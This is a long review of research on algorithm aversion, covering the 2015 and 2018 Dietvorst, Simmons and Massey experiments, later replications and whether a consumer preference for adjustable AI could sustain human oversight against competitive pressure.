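# Algorithm aversion and the market for AI that people can adjust

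## What algorithm aversion is and how a preference could shape a market

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human's judgement over that of an algorithm that performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), where their experiments showed that people drop an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they found people considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. If that preference holds outside the laboratory, companies that sell AI may have a commercial reason to keep humans in charge of it, though whether that reason would last is a harder question.

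In this literature, an algorithm is any mechanical rule or model that produces a forecast, a recommendation or an action. Regression equations and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) both count.

A navigation app's algorithm is the procedure that combines traffic data, estimates how long each route will take and recommends one. A driver shows algorithm aversion by ignoring the app's routes even though they are, on average, at least as fast as the driver's own choices. The algorithm is modifiable if the app accepts changes to its route, whether any change or only those within a set limit, such as detours of up to five minutes. Outcome control is the right to change the route after the app has produced it. Process control is a say in how the app arrives at a route, for example which data it uses or whether it minimises time or fuel. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022),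 in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, make the same distinction between modifying a model's predictions and influencing the tool's development. An override is a decision in a particular case, such as turning right when the app recommends turning left.

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" in different ways. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that some apply it when nobody knows whether the algorithm or the person performs better, and some even when the person does. Preferring a human may be sensible in those cases. Aversion is puzzling under the narrower definition, which requires that the algorithm perform at least as well as the person.

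### Why researchers thought aversion costly

The evidence against human judgement is older than the term "algorithm aversion". In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts about people with those of a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did as well as the experts or better in every study. In one comparison, from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less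 well.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled a larger set of 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the human judges were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. In most of the studies the judges had all of the formula's information and more, which should have helped them. Yet Grove and Meehl complained that most professionals still relied on their own judgement.

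Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that crude formulas do so well almost by definition, because of how Meehl set up the contest. The question has only a few possible answers, the data are machine-readable, and each forecaster's score is an average over all cases. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and 70 of them will succeed. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. A judge who sees only those records cannot tell the 70 from the 30, so each departure from the rule is more likely to lose a point than to gain one.

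The argument also allows for overriding a formula when a person has information it lacks. Meehl's own example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but this Friday has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly put the chance near zero. Similarly, a driver who can see a fallen tree across the recommended road is right to take another route. Meehl accepted that people may notice such things, but he said one should still count how often their exceptions turn out to be correct. The 136 studies establish that formulas win on average over many cases of one type, which doesn't rule out such exceptions.

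Recent work suggests that reluctance to follow algorithms still makes people less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point on a task of identifying aircraft with AI advice. The public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point group 44.4%, and in both groups this error was more common than accepting wrong advice. This measure is loose because it counts every rejection of correct advice as aversion. Some participants may have had nothing against machines but trusted their own judgment of the aircraft more.

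### Proposed causes

Sunstein and Gaffe list many explanations for algorithm aversion. People may want agency because they value choosing for its own sake, want the result to be their own doing, or want the practice. Someone planning a holiday may turn down a better itinerary because the planning is part of the fun. People may be less tolerant of errors when a machine makes them. Dietvorst and colleagues describe a driver who abandons the usual route on a hunch, arrives 20 minutes late and shrugs it off, but who would lose confidence in a GPS that made the same mistake. People may also believe that their case is unique and that a general rule will miss what is particular about it. This fits MIT Sloan's summary of a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personalisation. Experts have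 a similar belief, that long experience has given them knowledge no algorithm could have. Sunstein and Gaffe also list moral unease (about bail decisions, for instance) and ignorance of why algorithms perform well.

Some of these causes are much more likely than others to sustain a market for adjustable AI. Information can correct ignorance. Users have less reason to lose patience with a system that makes fewer mistakes, and a system that takes in more personal detail weakens the complaint that algorithms overlook what is unique about each person. If any of these causes supports lasting demand, it is probably the wish for agency, because that wish need not depend on a false belief about performance. A driver can know that a navigation app is faster and still enjoy finding the way.

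But this wish is far from universal. Sunstein and Gaffe suspect that some people hand decisions to an algorithm because they find choosing unpleasant. Others may give up control when keeping it would mean losing too much. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) ran three experiments with 841 people, who compared human and algorithmic decision-makers offering different amounts of control and different benefits. They found limited evidence that people are averse to algorithms by default. Participants cared about both control and benefits, and the weight they gave to each differed between financial and romantic decisions.

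### The market question

The demand for control matters to a wider argument about where competition leads. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by what they buy, and because they need human labour and thought to run. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would weaken both of these safeguards. Copying a trained system takes only computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would then lose ground to rivals that cede control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". This could happen simply because each firm follows its own incentives, even if AI systems never conspire and their abilities never leap suddenly.

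Kulveit and colleagues consider consumer resistance, such as boycotts and purchases guided by values, and list cultural norms that favour human agency among possible remedies. They expect little from either in the long run, because people who lose their wages have less to spend and so less influence on the market, and because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Their account depends on uninterrupted progress in AI, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes is a shared assumption. Their argument is strongest if that assumption is granted, which is also the hardest test for any consumer preference that is supposed to last as machines improve.

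Kulveit and colleagues treat oversight as a burden on the firm that keeps it, and a consumer preference for control would matter to that part of their argument. If buyers want control and will pay for it, control is part of the product, and a firm that removes it loses customers. Control might even improve results if people would otherwise refuse the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80% of cases and its user in 70%. A user who refuses the algorithm is right 70% of the time. A user who accepts it because they can override it, and then overrides a fifth of its outputs with their usual 70% accuracy, is right in 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78% of cases. That is two percentage points below the algorithm alone but eight above the user alone. The seller then doesn't have to choose between control and performance, at least as long as users might otherwise refuse the algorithm.

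For the taste to become a lasting market force, however, four conditions must hold: persistence, payment, effect and survival under competition.

Persistence means that the preference continues as systems improve and users gain experience with them. The evidence so far suggests that general dislike of AI is a weak basis for a business. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants across two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They describe consumer resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artefact of how researchers study it. But that average concerns attitudes to AI in general, and people could still want to adjust AI after they stop disliking it.

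For control to be worth selling, its value to a customer, *v*, must exceed *c* + *d*, where *c* is what the seller spends per customer to build and support it, and *d* is the value of what the customer loses through worse results, such as later arrivals after ill-judged detours. Survey answers are a poor guide to *v*. Sunstein and Gaffe cite emerging evidence that people use algorithmic advice more consistently in actual judgements than their replies to hypothetical questions would suggest. A better measure is the control premium, the expected earnings a person gives up to make a decision personally.

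The control must also change outcomes. A button that alters nothing can satisfy customers and may cost almost nothing to provide, so they can easily pay enough to cover its cost, but it does nothing to keep a human in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues would press hardest on the condition of survival under competition, which requires control to keep its customers even when a rival offers less of it at a lower price or with better results. As algorithms improve, a typical override loses more performance, so *d* rises. Unless *v* rises with it, a product that was profitable one year can later lose its market even if people's preferences stay the same. The exception is broken-leg cases, where users regularly know something that the system does not. Their changes then improve the result, so *d* is negative and control would sell on performance even to buyers with no taste for it. How long that lasts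 depends on how soon the data includes the missing information.

### Nominal and effective control, and who pays

A right to intervene gives people effective control if it changes the result in the cases that matter, and only nominal control if it seldom changes the result. How often people use a control is an unreliable sign of whether it is effective. Passengers hardly ever pull a train's emergency brake, but it is effective because the train stops when they do. Users of a navigation app might request a detour every day, but they have only nominal control if the app accepts the detour and then steers them back to its original route at the next junction. Kulveit and colleagues describe the political equivalent, a state in which citizens vote and oversight boards meet while AI systems draft the laws and carry them out.

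If being able to adjust an algorithm slightly is enough to make people accept it, as the 2018 experiments suggest, a seller can meet the demand by offering very little control. Offering more would risk overrides that worsen the results, and customers who care mainly about the feeling of choosing may never notice the difference. Demand for adjustable AI could therefore be strong even if people had almost no influence over what it does.

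The buyer of an algorithm is also often not its user. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a study of ride-sharing drivers who tended to disregard an algorithm's advice on where to go when it clashed with their own experience. Its designers wanted to use all drivers together efficiently, and an individual driver could sometimes have earned more by ignoring the advice, though Sunstein and Gaffe think that many, perhaps most, would have done better to follow it. The drivers' apparent aversion may partly be a conflict of interest. In such cases the driver values being able to override the algorithm, but the company decides whether to allow it and may see each override as a loss.

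A user's preference for control influences the seller only to the extent that the buyer has reason to care about it, for instance because employees leave the tool unused or resign. Conversely, a manager may pay for an approval step that the staff consider a nuisance. Some of the people with the most at stake, such as a defendant whose bail depends on a risk score, neither buy nor use the algorithm, so their preferences have no influence on the sale.

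## The 2015 experiments: people drop an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that people trust an algorithm until they see it make the kind of mistake they would forgive in a person. They tested this in five experiments in which participants chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a human.

### The admissions task and its variants

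In Study 1, 361 people at the Wharton School's behavioural laboratory in Philadelphia played MBA admissions officers. They forecast how successful real past students had been, as a percentile of their class. The measure of success gave equal weight to grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and job success two years after graduation. Participants saw eight facts about each applicant, including undergraduate degree, admissions test scores and interview quality, and learned that a statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

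The experiment then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group of 90 forecast the success of 15 applicants and learned after each forecast how the student had done. Another 90 made no forecasts but saw the model's, alongside the true results. A third group of 90 made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, so they could compare the two. The remaining 91 made no forecasts at this stage and saw none of the model's.

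Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. The choice covered all ten applicants, so nobody could use the model for only some of them or correct a forecast that looked wrong.

In Study 2, all participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b moved to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where participants predicted how a US state ranked among the 50 for departing airline passengers. After ten practice rounds, they chose a forecaster for a single paid prediction. Study 4 went back to the admissions task, but participants chose between the model and another person.

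| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the model | Average error in practice: model / human | Average bonus: model / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA success (percentile) | Own forecasts | 23.1 / 26.7 | $1.78 / $1.38 |
| 2 | 206 | MBA success (percentile) | Own forecasts | 22.6 / 29.1 | $1.77 / $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers (rank) | Own forecasts | 4.3 / 8.5 | $0.48 / $0.31 |
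| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers (rank) | Own forecasts | 4.4 / 8.3 | $0.49 / $0.30 |
| 4 | 354 | MBA success (percentile) | Another participant's forecasts | 23.1 / 26.7 | $1.79 / $1.38 |

The model was more accurate than people every time, with human errors 15–29% larger in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. But the admissions model was good only in comparison with people. Its bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that it came within five percentiles of the truth less than one time in five. Someone who ignored the applications and guessed the 50th percentile for every student would be off by about 25 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the model and slightly better than the participants. People who watched this model saw it miss repeatedly, often by a lot.

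### What people chose

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. The reported test statistics imply that participants who saw both forecasters chose the model less often than those who had not seen it perform, by roughly 40 percentage points in Study 1, a little over 20 in Study 4 and around 15 in the two airline studies. These estimates assume that between 30% and 70% of participants chose the model overall.

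Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both the model and the human perform, 610 (83%) saw the model win in the practice rounds. They had the best evidence for choosing the model, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. When the comparison includes only those who saw the model win, the drop is still statistically significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4. It is not significant in Study 3a (p = 0.11), though Study 3b repeated the same procedure with more than twice as many people.

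Seeing the human forecaster err had no comparable effect. Participants who had just seen their own forecasts miss were not significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

### Lost confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this. Seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, even though the human made larger mistakes. People with no experience of the model started out more confident in it than in the human, which fits the evidence in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

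People overestimated the model's accuracy even after seeing it err. Study 1 participants who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to land within five percentiles 47% of the time, and themselves 37% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Those who had watched only the model lowered their estimate for it to 28%. Those who had only practised their own forecasting lowered their estimate for themselves to 27%, still about double their real success rate. Experience made people more realistic about both forecasters, but they had initially overestimated the model by more.

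The participants' choices are harder to defend. Those in Study 1 who saw both forecasters still expected the model to do slightly better than they would (37% against 32%). Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform usually bet on the human, as did a majority of those who were equally confident in both. Dietvorst later proposed that people rely on human judgement by default. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, he found that people ask whether an algorithm will meet some ambitious target, when they should ask whether it will beat the human. They therefore reject a model that misses the target in favour of a person who misses it by more.

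Very high expectations make this worse. In Study 3b, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines should be flawless, which leads people to treat any machine error as proof of a basic fault, while they more readily blame circumstances for a human's error.

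The general public may not hold that belief very firmly. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions such as whether an offender would reoffend. Few expected perfection, and respondents on average thought that about one algorithmic decision in four was wrong. They wanted far fewer errors, but did not consistently demand more of algorithms than of human experts. The survey is evidence against a general double standard, but respondents had not just watched a machine make mistakes with their own money at stake. A double standard could still appear once people see the errors happen.

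### When the alternative is another person

Participants in Studies 1 to 3 may have just liked their own forecasts. Study 4 ruled this out by having people bet on either the model or someone else's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues paired each of the 354 participants with someone from Study 1 and showed them exactly what that person had seen, including the same 15 applicants. Participants then chose between the model and that person's forecasts. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to choose it.

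In Study 4, someone or something else would make the forecasts whichever option participants chose. A wish for control therefore cannot explain why they dropped the model, and they were reacting to its errors instead. This matters for any argument that infers a market for control from algorithm aversion.

Self-regard may still have contributed to the aversion. People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger in Study 4 than against themselves in Study 1, and the researchers suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares two separate experiments. Study 2 gives firmer evidence that confidence in oneself affects the choice. When participants were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth rather than within five, they were more confident in their own ability and less likely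 to choose the model, though their confidence in the model barely changed.

### The appeal of being exactly right

Another explanation for these choices does not assume that people tolerate errors less when a machine makes them. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one bothers them more than an equal difference between two bad forecasts. They may therefore choose a forecaster with a larger average error if it has a better chance of being almost exactly right.

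Suppose an algorithm's sales forecasts are always off by 4 units. A manager's forecasts are exactly right a quarter of the time and off by 6 units the rest of the time, so the manager's average error is 4.5 and the algorithm is more accurate on average. Suppose also that a shop owner's annoyance grows with the square root of the error. Each of the algorithm's forecasts then causes an annoyance of √4 = 2, while the manager's cause ¾ × √6 ≈ 1.84 on average, so the owner prefers the manager. A statistician who penalises the square of the error would prefer the algorithm, because its average squared error is 16 and the manager's is 27. If sales were perfectly predictable, a good algorithm would be right every time and the owner would have no reason to take a chance on the manager.

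The theory therefore predicts that people will reject even the best possible algorithm when the outcome is hard to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti found this in nine experiments with 4,820 people. According to Chicago Booth, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as the task became more uncertain, although the algorithm always followed the best available strategy. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average. Dietvorst says human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything".

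In a later experiment, reported in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine" for 20 practice rounds, then chose whether to use their own prediction or a model's for one paid round. For half of them, the model was always off by 1. For the rest, it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both versions had the same average error and the same expected bonus of $0.90, but 36% of people chose the model when it was always off by 1, compared with 51% when it was sometimes exactly right. Only 11 of the 501 had beaten the model in the practice rounds, so nearly everyone who refused it could expect a smaller bonus.

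People do not always prefer a model that is sometimes perfect, though. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, one model was always off by 1, while the other was perfect in two rounds out of ten and off by 4 or 8 in the rest. The expected bonus was again equal, and 92% chose the model that was always off by 1.

Diminishing sensitivity can explain part of the 2015 results. In Study 3b, people who had not seen the model perform expected it to get 14 to 17 more states exactly right than they would. Those who had seen it expected a lead of only 6 or 7 states. If people care most about perfect forecasts, seeing the model perform made it much less attractive. But they still expected it to do better than they would, and diminishing sensitivity alone gives no reason to prefer a forecaster that seems both less likely to be perfect and less accurate. Among participants who thought the model was more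 likely than they were to be perfect, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. The remaining eight-point gap suggests that seeing a model fail also puts people off in some other way. In the number-machine experiment, almost half the participants turned down even the model with the more appealing pattern of errors.

### How far the results reach

The 2015 participants were mostly young adults in a university laboratory, whose average ages were 21 to 24, or online workers, whose average ages were in the thirties. None of the studies recruited admissions officers or others who forecast for a living. The stakes were at most $10 in the laboratory and $1 online.

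Participants also chose only once, before the paid rounds, and could not switch afterwards. In contrast, someone who abandons a navigation app can try it again the next day. Dietvorst notes that people may weigh errors differently when they consider many predictions at once. Someone who wants to be right on a single prediction may care more about average accuracy when setting a rule for the whole year.

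Dietvorst and colleagues disclose that similar studies they ran before Study 3a had produced some weaker results. They therefore ran Study 3b, aiming to recruit 1,000 people, and the effect held. However, the drop was large in Study 1 and much smaller in the airline task. This difference and the earlier weak results suggest that the effect is less uniform than five successes in five studies would imply.

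The human forecasters made 13% to 97% more error than the models, and the researchers did not know whether people would still avoid the models if the gap were much larger. They did not think the question was urgent because statistical formulas rarely have a bigger advantage. That reasoning does not apply to AI systems that outperform people many times over.

### Algorithms that visibly improve

The models in the 2015 studies did not learn from their mistakes, and participants seem to have assumed this. In Studies 2 to 4, they rated the human better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that belief explains why people judged the model's errors harshly, they should be more forgiving of an algorithm they can see getting better.

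Berger, Adam and colleagues (*Watch Me Improve*, 2020) tested this with 452 online participants who played the manager of a call centre and estimated the number of calls on a given day. After eight practice rounds, they made one paid estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The adviser was either an "industry expert" or "prediction software". Some participants had not seen the adviser's earlier estimates. Others had seen them during the practice rounds, where the adviser's errors either stayed about the same size or steadily shrank.

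The measure was the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. A manager who starts at 4,000 calls, hears 5,000 and settles on 4,600 has given the advice a weight of 60%.

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen to err without improving | Seen to err but improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

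Familiarity with the software cut its influence almost in half, and seeing it improve restored most of that influence. The improving software had a higher average error over the practice rounds (6.3%, against 5.5% for the version that stayed the same), and both ended with about the same error, so participants were responding to the trend. The evidence that people held the software to a stricter standard than the expert is weaker, because the gap between 39.9% and 64.2% was only marginally significant.

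The loss of trust was also less of a mistake here than in 2015. In a pretest, people working alone made errors of 5.5% on average, so the adviser was about as good as they were. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, it is best to give each a weight of 50%. Participants who had watched the software fail to improve gave it somewhat less weight than that, while those who had never seen it work gave it far too much.

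Longer experience also seems to help. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, had participants predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. According to a later summary in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, practice and regular feedback taught people the limits of their own ability, and they used the algorithm more often. Fifteen practice rounds may be enough for people to see a model err, but too few to convince them that they predict less accurately than it does.

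People's reaction to an algorithm's errors is a poor basis for selling adjustable AI, because it should weaken as users see systems improve or accumulate a long record of comparisons. An algorithm that has stopped improving could lose some of the goodwill it gained, but only if it still errs often enough for people to notice.

Diminishing sensitivity is more likely to last, because progress can't make a truly unpredictable outcome predictable. Investors and managers who forecast demand may keep preferring a human, who has a chance of making a perfect forecast, to a machine with a smaller average error. A seller could still persuade some of them to use the machine without giving them any control over it. In the number-machine experiment, changing the pattern of the model's errors raised its use by 15 percentage points. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested a different remedy, which was to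 give people control.

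## The 2018 experiments: a small right to adjust raises use

The people who rejected the model in the 2015 experiments could only use its forecasts unchanged or not use them at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave some participants the same choice and offered others a model whose forecasts they could change.

In Study 1, 288 people at the Wharton laboratory predicted the percentile scores of 20 real American high school seniors on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, including the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students made forecasts from the same nine facts. Participants learned at the start that these forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so they knew the model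 was imperfect without seeing it make mistakes. They earned a $5 bonus if their average error was five percentiles or less, and $1 less for each further five percentiles of error.

The experiment randomly assigned people to four groups. The first group chose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. The second group had the same choice but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. The third group also had this choice but could overrule the model completely for 10 of the 20 students. In these three groups, people who declined the model made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Instead of choosing, the fourth group saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

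Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule half the forecasts. The groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more because more of them used the model, not because they were better at forecasting.

People who chose the adjustable model used their freedom sparingly. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.71 on average, and only 39% of those who could override ten forecasts used all ten overrides. When people could ignore the model entirely, their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 when people made forecasts without seeing the model's.

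### The effect in other tasks

An earlier version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* includes a test in which 1,040 online workers did the airline-passenger task from the 2015 studies. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share rose to 75% when they could move each forecast by up to five ranks, and to 77% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

However, people who could overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate as a group than people given the fixed model, even though far more of them chose to use the model. On the forecasts they could change, those who chose it moved its predictions by 4.17 ranks on average, about as much as its average error of 4.3. Small changes to every forecast reduced accuracy less than unlimited changes to half of them, and people found the two options about equally attractive.

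In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average, and average demand was 190. When people could not change the predictions, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could move each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. This comparison includes only 180 people, because the other 100 could use the predictions freely and had no choice to make. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the gap of 23 percentage points is close to those in the original online studies.

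They also tested whether an explanation could raise use of the model. About half the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, against 60.2% of the rest, a difference that was not significant. This is weak evidence against explanations in general. People saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. Detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one observed would also have taken about 1,300 people. But a right to adjust did raise use in the same modest sample, and it did not require participants to understand anything about the model.

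Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the 2018 test on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, another website that recruits people for online studies. Their 2023 paper, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that the results only partly confirmed the effect and revealed problems with reproducing it. The effect has appeared in several tasks, but it may not appear in every sample.

### How little control is enough

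Study 2 of the 2018 paper tested how tightly adjustments could be limited before fewer people chose the model. The participants were 816 online workers, who did the student forecasting task. Of those who could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. Among those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%, and the differences between these three groups were not significant.

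The table compares each limit with the typical error of the model it applied to.

| Test | Model's average error | Limit on each change | Limit as a share of the error | Chose the model: fixed / adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Study 1 | 17.5 percentiles | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% / 76% |
| 2018, Study 2 | 17.5 percentiles | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% / 71% |
| 2018, Study 2 | 17.5 percentiles | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% / 71% |
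| 2018, Study 2 | 17.5 percentiles | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% / 68% |
| Airline passengers | 4.3 ranks | 5 ranks | 116% | 47% / 75% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 80 bicycles | 50 bicycles | 63% | 51% / 74% |

The loosest limit on adjustments was ten times the strictest, relative to the error the adjustments were meant to correct. Yet the share of people who accepted an adjustable model stayed between 68% and 76%.

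A limit of two percentiles gives people almost no influence over the result. Participants with this limit changed the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. If all of those changes had been in the right direction, the average error would have fallen from 17.5 to about 16.2, and if all had been in the wrong direction, it would have risen to about 18.8. Even someone who always used the full two percentiles would have had an average error between about 15.5 and 19.5. The bonus was $0.20 for any average error between 15 and 20, so when the model performed as advertised, adjusting it could not change what a participant earned. Adjustments could affect pay only if the model's error on those 20 students was close to a step in the payment scale.

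A limit of 2 percentiles gives users only nominal control, since a student whom the model misplaces by 40 percentiles will still be misplaced by at least 38. A limit of 10 percentiles can turn an error of 17.5 into one of 7.5 if the user knows which way to move the forecast. Participants were about as willing to accept the model with either limit. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it.

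Sellers may not always be able to get by with such a small concession. With about 200 people in each group, the data are compatible with the 10-percentile limit attracting up to 12 percentage points more people than the 2-percentile limit. Nobody tested a limit of 1 percentile or 20 percentiles.

More importantly, each participant saw only one limit, which made it hard to judge whether two percentiles was a lot. A customer choosing between rival products would often have other limits to compare it with. Participants also chose before they had made any adjustments, whereas someone who uses a product for months has time to discover that its controls do very little.

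### Why more freedom did not mean effective control

Letting people adjust a forecast more makes their control effective only if they can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with the same student forecasting task and 292 participants in Switzerland. Everyone chose between recommendations from the model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could change it as much as they liked.

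The people who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply approving them. But their changes made the forecasts slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept the recommendations unchanged.

Participants also changed the worst recommendations less often, and by less, than the others. Sele and Chugunova picked out the worst quarter of the recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. They had full authority to correct the largest errors but could not recognise them, and Sele and Chugunova conclude that they failed to act as an "emergency brake".

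That is not very surprising, because participants had exactly the same facts as the model and received no feedback on their accuracy. They had no extra information like Professor Glotz's broken leg, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may do harm where people do have such information. The results therefore apply more to people who oversee a system without any extra knowledge than to, for example, a shop manager who has heard that a festival is coming to town.

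Wrong advice can also impair the judgement of the people who are supposed to catch it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated automated decisions about defendants. Participants received support from a supposed AI system either before or after they made their own judgements. Incorrect support affected their decisions.

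*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports similar evidence about general-purpose AI models. In its experiment, people received AI advice on how to invest a pension and were free to ignore it. Two models with identical information could give materially different advice, and a substantial part of that difference carried over into people's portfolios, even though they did not fully follow the advice. A saver can therefore make the final decision and still end up with a riskier pension because of the provider's choice of model. The experiment does not show whether the freedom to ignore the advice made people more willing to use it, because every participant had that freedom.

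### Satisfaction and the move towards full reliance

In the experiments described so far, people chose a method before they had used it. Study 3 of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* had 818 online workers use a method before choosing one. They made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, a random half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a random quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the rest could change the forecasts freely. Participants then rated the method, learned how accurate they had been and chose a method for the second round.

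People who could make adjustments were more satisfied than those who could not, and those limited to 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. But people who could make adjustments were not significantly more confident that their method performed well, and it did not perform better. In the first round, the unchanged model was significantly more accurate than free adjustment and about as accurate as limited adjustment. Average bonuses were almost the same, at $0.19 for the unchanged model and for limited adjustment, and $0.18 for free adjustment.

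In the second round, everyone could choose the model alone, their own forecasts alone or an adjustable version of the model. The adjustable version had the 10-percentile limit for some participants and no limit for others. The average errors were as follows.

| Method in the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, freely adjustable | 20.25 |
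| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 |

The gap between the first two methods is too small to be meaningful. People chose their own method, so some of the other differences could reflect differences between the people who chose each one. However, people were randomly assigned which adjustable version they were offered, and those offered the limited version made smaller errors overall than those offered the freely adjustable one. Limited control therefore looks worth offering for a seller, because it pleased users as much as free control did and the loss in accuracy, *d*, was close to zero.

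The demand for control may not last. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose to use it alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. The other figures in this table are estimates based on the group sizes that the paper's statistical tests imply.

| First-round method | Model alone | Adjustable model | Own forecasts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
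| Adjustable model (limited or free) | 30% | about 52% | about 18% |
| Model alone | 12% | about 73% | about 15% |

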